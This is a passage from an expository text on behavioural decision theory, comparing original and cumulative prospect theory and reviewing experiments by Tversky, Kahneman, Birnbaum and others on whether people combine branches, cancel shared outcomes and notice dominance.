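Every difference in brackets is positive, and w rises with probability. For a dominating prospect, every Pᵢ is at least as high and at least one is higher, so its value must be higher. When a prospect has just two gains and no chance of paying nothing, P₁ is 1 and the formula becomes v(y) + w(p)[v(x) − v(y)], the 1979 segregation equation. The original theory therefore already used cumulative weights for these prospects.

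Starmer finds it unappealing that, with such weights, a small change in an outcome can greatly alter its weight if it changes the ranking, while a large change that leaves the ranking alone has no effect on the weight. In the example, raising the prize of 99 to 101 makes it the top prize, and its weight rises from .0547 to .1316. But the weight of the 100 falls by the same amount, so the value of the prospect rises only from 18.58 to 18.76.

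Tversky and Kahneman had another reason for the change. In 1979 they had called extending their equations to any number of outcomes "straightforward", but in 1992 they wrote that separate weighting was not readily extended to prospects with many outcomes. In an extreme example, a prospect has nineteen prizes, 91, 92 and so on up to 109, each with probability .05, and a .05 chance of paying nothing. With v(x) = x, separate weighting makes it worth .1316 × 1,900, or about 250, more than twice its best prize. Under the cumulative formula, the weights of the nineteen prizes add up to w(.95), or about .79, so the prospect is worth between 72 and 87.

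Tversky and Kahneman noted that they could instead have kept separate weighting by retaining the detection of dominance and scaling the weights to add up to one. Scaling alone is not enough. With w(.90) = .7117 as the weight for winning nothing, scaling gives (100, .10) a value of 20.7 and the dominated prospect a value of 26.9. The cumulative formula solves both problems in one step and keeps most of the original predictions. If the weighting function is the same for gains and losses, the two versions agree on every prospect with two outcomes, counting zero as an outcome, and on every prospect with one gain, one loss and a chance of nothing. These include the options in nearly all the choice problems described so far.

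### What happened to each operation

| Operation in 1979 | Its place in the 1992 theory |
|---|---|
| Coding | Part of a "framing" phase that comes before valuation |
| Segregation | Follows from the formula |
| Combination | Follows from the formula |
| Detection of dominance | Follows from the formula |
| Cancellation | A heuristic outside the formula |
| Simplification | A heuristic outside the formula |

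In the framing phase, people form a picture of the possible acts, events and outcomes, and the formula applies to this picture. The formula still requires a reference point, so coding remains essential. *Third-generation prospect theory* (Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden, 2008) later allowed the reference point to be uncertain while keeping the rank-dependent weights.

Cancellation matters more to the predictions under the 1992 theory than under the original, although the 1992 theory dropped it. With separate weighting, a shared branch normally adds the same amount to the value of both prospects, so removing it does not affect the choice. With cumulative weights, removing it can change the weights of the other branches. In Kahneman and Tversky's example (200, .20; 100, .50; −50, .30), the weight of the 100 is w(.70) − w(.20), or .273. If the 200 is removed, the 100 becomes the top prize and its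 weight is w(.50), or .421.

Tversky and Kahneman's data suggest that people often don't cancel the parts that options share. They asked 156 money managers to choose between prospects that depended on how the Dow Jones index would change by the next day's close. In one problem, the first option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The second paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The other problem was the same except that both options paid nothing for a change below 30. Anyone who cancelled what the options shared would have faced the same choice twice. But 68 per cent chose the sure $25,000 in the first problem, while 77 per cent chose the chance of $75,000 in the second, and 53 per cent made both choices.

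The cumulative formula explains the switch if people do not cancel, because removing the middle event reduces decision weight more when the gain was certain than when it was already uncertain. But the experiment is a weak test of cancellation. An option that pays $25,000 whatever happens gives people little reason to divide it into parts and look for one it shares with the other option.

Tversky and Kahneman still thought that people sometimes cancel common components and ignore small differences. They wrote that such shortcuts "do not readily lend themselves to formal analysis", because their use depends on the wording of the problem, the context and the way the experimenter elicits a preference. The 1992 theory is no better than its predecessor at predicting whether people will overweight a very small probability or ignore it. Starmer describes its references to editing as "virtually asides",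 and he accepts that dropping the editing phase leaves some framing effects unexplained. But the 1992 theory gave economists a single function that they could use much like expected utility.

### The cost of the new formula

Tversky and Kahneman admitted that the 1992 theory could no longer explain violations of dominance where the dominance is hard to see, such as those they had reported in 1986. The 1979 theory can accommodate these violations because a person who fails to notice the dominance evaluates both prospects and may give the dominated one a higher value. The cumulative formula always gives the dominated prospect the lower value, even when the person doesn't notice the dominance.

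The change also makes one of the original problems harder to explain. Of the 68 people who answered Problem 13, 82 per cent preferred (4,000, .25; 2,000, .25) to (6,000, .25). The 1979 formula explains this because all three prizes have the weight π(.25), and the concavity of v makes v(4,000) + v(2,000) greater than v(6,000). In the cumulative formula, the weight of the 2,000 is only w(.50) − w(.25). With the median estimates of 1992, this is .130, while the other two prizes each have a weight of .291. The median value function, x to the power .88, then makes the single prize worth about 614 and the pair about 534, so the formula predicts the opposite of what most people chose. It would fit the majority only if v were much more sharply curved, with an exponent of about .6. In the version with losses, 70 per cent chose (−6,000, .25) over (−4,000, .25; −2,000, .25), and the median estimates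 again predict the reverse.

These estimates come from different people and a different currency, so the mismatch does not refute cumulative weighting. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that the formula would be accurate in detail. They suspected that decision weights also depend on how a prospect is described and on the number and spacing of its outcomes. If so, splitting a prize into two branches that pay the same amount could change a choice, which the 1992 formula rules out. The 1979 theory allows this when someone overlooks the match and so fails to combine the branches.

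## Experiments on whether people combine, cancel and notice dominance

Researchers can test whether people combine and cancel without knowing anyone's value function or weighting function. If people always combine branches with the same prize, then splitting a 10 per cent chance of $12 into two separate 5 per cent chances of $12 cannot change their choice, a property psychologists call coalescing. If people always cancel a branch that both options share, then changing the prize on that branch to the same new prize in both options cannot change their choice either. This property is called restricted branch independence.

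People who violate coalescing do not always combine, and people who violate restricted branch independence do not always cancel. Satisfying either property does not show that people edit, because cumulative weighting implies coalescing and separate weighting implies restricted branch independence, even without editing.

### Obvious and hidden dominance

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) used two pairs of lotteries to test whether people notice dominance. Each lottery was a box of marbles, and the colour of a randomly drawn marble decided the payment.

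| Lottery | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | – | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | – | 2%: lose $15 |

B is at least as good as A for every colour, and all 88 people who saw this pair chose B. Merging equal payments turns A into C and B into D, so D is better than C. Yet 58 per cent of another 124 people chose C, although one in ten of them would play their choice for real money.

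Separate weighting explains why C appeals to someone who misses the dominance. C's 1 per cent chance of $30 is a separate branch, which gets a weight of .055 with the median weights of 1992. In D, that 1 per cent instead raises the chance of $45 from 6 to 7 per cent, which adds a weight of only .012. D also has two losing branches, while C has one.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people commonly combine branches if they have not detected a dominated option. This means that people check for dominance before they combine branches, an order that the 1979 paper had left open. Only this order can explain the choices between A and B, because anyone who combined first would have turned A and B into C and D, and many of the 88 should then have picked the worse lottery.

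Dominance is also hard to see when it depends on two decisions together. In another problem, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73 per cent of people, and together they give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the totals, everyone chose the better combination.

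### A recipe for hiding dominance

Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, raised two objections to the marble experiment. The 58 per cent who chose C are not significantly more than half, so the second pair may have confused people into choosing at random. The two pairs also differ in more than their branches. A green marble wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D, and Tversky and Kahneman thought that this mismatch helped hide the dominance.

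Birnbaum devised a way to hide dominance more effectively. It starts from ($96, .90; $12, .10). Splitting the lower branch and raising one part slightly gives a better prospect, ($96, .90; $14, .05; $12, .05). Splitting the upper branch and lowering one part gives a worse one, ($96, .85; $90, .05; $12, .10). Of 342 participants who saw these prospects as tickets in an urn, 71 per cent chose the worse one. The same participants also chose between ($96, .85; $96, .05; $14, .05; $12, .05) and ($96, .85; $90, .05; $12, .05; $12, .05), which are the same two prospects with the branches split to match, and only 6 per cent chose the worse one.

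In a further experiment with 157 students, Birnbaum independently varied whether the branches were merged or split and whether the marble colours matched. With merged branches, about 75 per cent of choices went to the dominated prospect when the colours matched and 74 per cent when they did not. With split branches, the figures were 15 and 17 per cent. So the 1986 result probably came largely from merging the branches, with little effect from the colours.

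Showing the prospects as pie charts or lists of individual tickets made little difference. Across twelve such conditions, people chose the dominated prospect 64 per cent of the time when branches were merged and 12 per cent when they were split. One display gave the chance of winning each prize or more, which is what a person has to compare to check for dominance. It raised the rate of dominated choices to 83 per cent, against 62 per cent in its control group.

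A majority choosing the dominated prospect contradicts the 1992 formula but not the 1979 theory, which allows people to overlook dominance. Birnbaum argues that the drop from 71 to 6 per cent refutes combination, but this is less clear, because people may look for dominance before they combine. If they do, the matching branches let them find it, and they choose without combining.

The results also fit people who neither combine branches nor look for dominance. Suppose they treat the $12 as certain, weight every other branch separately as displayed, and value money in proportion to its amount. With the median weights, they would value the worse prospect at 77.2 and the better one at 72.0. Splitting the branches to match leaves the worse prospect at 77.2 but raises the better one to 78.2, so they would then prefer the better one.

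Birnbaum explains the results with the transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model, which has no editing phase. It values a prospect as a weighted average of its prizes. Each branch starts with a weight that depends on its probability, then passes part of that weight to every branch with a lower prize. With three branches and the standard settings, each branch passes a quarter of its weight to each lower one. Splitting the lowest branch therefore makes a prospect less attractive, and splitting the highest makes it more attractive.

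In the better prospect of the recipe, the $96 has a probability of .90 but gets only 40 per cent of the total weight. In the worse prospect, the $96 and the $90 together get 63 per cent. The model values the better prospect at 45.8 and the worse one at 63.1. After the matching split, it values the better one at 53.1 and the worse one at 51.4. Birnbaum predicted in 1997, before anyone had tested it, that people would choose the dominated prospect.

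### Taking the Allais paradox apart

A cleaner test of combination needs options where neither dominates the other, such as those in the Allais paradox. In these choices, which Maurice Allais described in 1953, people contradict expected utility theory when a part common to both options changes. Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom (2008), in *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, broke the paradox into steps that each change only one thing.

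Johnson and Longbottom designed new display formats that they expected would make people combine and cancel. In one experiment, 408 undergraduates chose between urns that each held 20 tickets. The display listed every ticket in columns, so participants could cancel by matching the shared tickets by eye.

| Safe option | Risky option | Chose the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tickets of $40, 16 of $2 | 2 tickets of $98, 18 of $2 | 62% |
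| 2 of $40, 2 of $40, 16 of $2 | 2 of $98, 2 of $2, 16 of $2 | 45% |
| 2 of $40, 2 of $40, 16 of $40 | 2 of $98, 2 of $2, 16 of $40 | 43% |
| 2 of $40, 2 of $40, 16 of $98 | 2 of $98, 2 of $2, 16 of $98 | 55% |
| 4 of $40, 16 of $98 | 2 of $2, 18 of $98 | 11% |

Expected utility theory requires a person to make the same choice in every row. The paradox is the fall from 62 per cent in the top row to 11 per cent in the bottom row.

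The bottom two rows contain the same options, but splitting the branches raised the share of people choosing the risky one from 11 to 55 per cent. Of those who answered differently in the two rows, 191 chose the risky option only when the branches were split, and 12 chose it only when they were merged. This result contradicts the 1992 formula, whatever value and weighting functions are used. It also contradicts the assumption that people combine branches before they evaluate the options. Kahneman still held that assumption in 2003, when he wrote that most decision makers combine them "spontaneously".

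Changing only the 16 shared tickets from $2 to $98 raised the share choosing the risky option from 45 to 55 per cent, with 94 people switching to it and 55 switching away. This effect is much smaller, but it contradicts consistent cancellation, and it contradicts separate weighting even if people do no editing. The 1992 formula allows a shared branch to matter, but with its usual weighting curve, the change should have made the risky option less popular. The formula also rules out any effect of splitting, so under it the whole paradox must come from the shared tickets, which in this experiment worked against the paradox.

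A defender of the 1979 theory could reply that people cancel before they combine. In the bottom row, one gamble has 16 tickets of $98 and the other has 18, so there is no matching branch to cancel. Splitting the branches creates a match, and a person who cancels it then faces a different problem. If people do this, the three middle rows should produce the same choices, and 45, 43 and 55 per cent are not far apart.

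A second series of choices is harder to reconcile with this reply. It had 17 shared tickets. When these tickets paid $7, 73 per cent of people chose the risky option, compared with 50 per cent when they paid $50 and 78 per cent when they paid $100. People who cancelled the shared tickets could not have produced this pattern. When the shared tickets paid $50, every ticket in the safe urn paid $50, so many people may have noticed the sure $50 and looked no further.

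The second series also supported the splitting account less strongly. At the low end, splitting reduced risky choices only from 78 to 73 per cent, compared with a fall from 81 to 48 per cent in an earlier experiment. At the high end, the effect was again large, as 29 per cent chose the risky option when the branches were merged and 78 per cent when they were split. The lists did not make dominance easier to see. In the recipe choice, 81 per cent of the same students took the dominated prospect, compared with 12 per cent after the matching split.

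The TAX model can also explain why Schmidt and Seidl's students avoided the €4 option when the display listed its losing marbles in two groups. In the model, the extra losing branch lowers the option's value.

### Split events and regret

If people fail to combine identical outcomes, their choices may form a cycle when a display lists a prize as two separate chances in one comparison and as a single chance in another. In *Non-transitive Choice*, Humphrey (1998) examined whether this had happened in experiments on regret theory, which assumes that people compare each outcome with what the other option would have paid.

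One set of options consisted of £18 with probability .3, £8 with probability .6 and £4 for certain. Regret theory predicts that some people will choose in a cycle, taking £8 over £18, £4 over £8, and £18 over £4. But the original display showed the £8 as two events of probability .3 when the alternative was £18, and as a single event of probability .6 when the alternative was £4. If π(.3) + π(.3) is greater than π(.6), the £8 option looks better in the first comparison than in the second, which could produce the same cycle even if regret played no part.

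In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, Starmer and Sugden (1998) repeated the experiments with the splitting held constant and concluded that splitting did not cause the cycles. For the £18, £8 and £4 options, 12 per cent of people showed the predicted cycle with the original display and 11 per cent with the controlled one. Humphrey objected that different people had seen the two displays, and that the second group seemed more cautious even on a problem that was identical in both. In his own experiment, he found some evidence that splitting matters, but also cycles that splitting could not explain.

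### Cycles that come from editing

The 1979 theory predicts a particular cycle in people's choices, because they may notice dominance in one pair of options and miss its implications in others. Starmer tested this prediction in *Cycling with Rules of Thumb* (1999) and reported "strong evidence" for it. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) list this experiment among several tests of transitivity that remain controversial. One difficulty is that someone who ranks three options consistently can still produce a cycle by making a single mistake in the three choices between pairs of them.

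In their 2016 experiment, Birnbaum and colleagues measured how often people make such mistakes. They asked 100 participants to choose between each pair of the three prospects in the recipe: the original, the better one and the worse one. If people notice dominance only in simple comparisons, they will prefer the better prospect to the original and the original to the worse one, but the worse one to the better one. Each block of 40 choices included two versions of every comparison, with slightly different numbers and the options in reversed positions.

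The analysis assumes that a person's real preference is the same in both versions, and that the two answers disagree only when one of them is an error. If each answer has probability e of being an error, the two will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). In the first block, 35 of the 100 participants gave conflicting answers when choosing between the better and the worse prospect, which implies that e is about .23. Such errors pull the observed shares towards 50 per cent, and correcting for them raises the estimated share who really preferred the worse prospect from 64 to 75 per cent.

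The correction has the opposite effect for cycles. In the first block, 13 people showed the predicted cycle in one version and 17 in the other, but only 3 showed it in both. A model with a separate error rate for each comparison estimated the share of true cycles at 8 per cent in the first block (95 per cent interval 0 to 21 per cent) and zero in the last (0 to 5 per cent). So a minority may have had cyclical preferences at the start, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they did. One participant showed the cycle in both versions in 8 of 27 blocks.

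The cycle was rare partly because people also missed the dominance in the supposedly simple comparisons. In the first block, about 60 per cent of choices favoured the worse prospect over the original, and 32 per cent favoured the original over the better one. A person who overlooks dominance often enough can have a transitive order that ranks a dominated prospect first.

### Special gambles, students and practice

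Birnbaum designed the recipe to produce violations, and they may be rare elsewhere. When he generated pairs of three-branch gambles at random, one option dominated the other in a third of the pairs, but the TAX model predicted a dominated choice in fewer than 2 pairs in 10,000. Assuming that people respect dominance will therefore cause little error for most gambles, which is a good reason to accept the 1992 formula as an approximation. The case against combination still holds, because splitting also changed choices in the Allais problems, where neither option dominates.

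Most of the participants were students, but people with more education also choose dominated prospects, though less often. In an earlier online study by Birnbaum, about 60 per cent of people with a college degree and about half of those with a doctorate chose the dominated prospect. The rate also fell with practice in the 2016 experiment, from 64 per cent in the first block to 47 per cent in the last. People may have learned to look for dominance, or they may have changed how they weight the branches.

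Another defence is that people edit only when something in the problem prompts them to. Starmer interprets the isolation effect as showing that people cancel what the options have in common only when it stands out. None of the experiments rules this out. But people did not reliably cancel the shared tickets even when the ticket lists put them side by side, so a defender needs to say what would count as standing out.

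People sometimes choose a dominated option even when the dominance is obvious. In Birnbaum (2023), *Dominance and transitivity*, 220 participants answered each problem four times. In some problems, one option paid at least as much as the other whichever colour of marble came up. Participants chose the dominated option between 4 and 18 per cent of the time, whereas nobody had chosen it in the marble problem of 1986. Almost all the violations came from people who generally preferred options with a narrow range of prizes, and they occurred when the dominated option had the narrower range. Among people with this preference, the rate after correction for error was 28 to 45 per cent. Birnbaum suggests that they were looking for the safe option and did not compare the prizes colour by colour.
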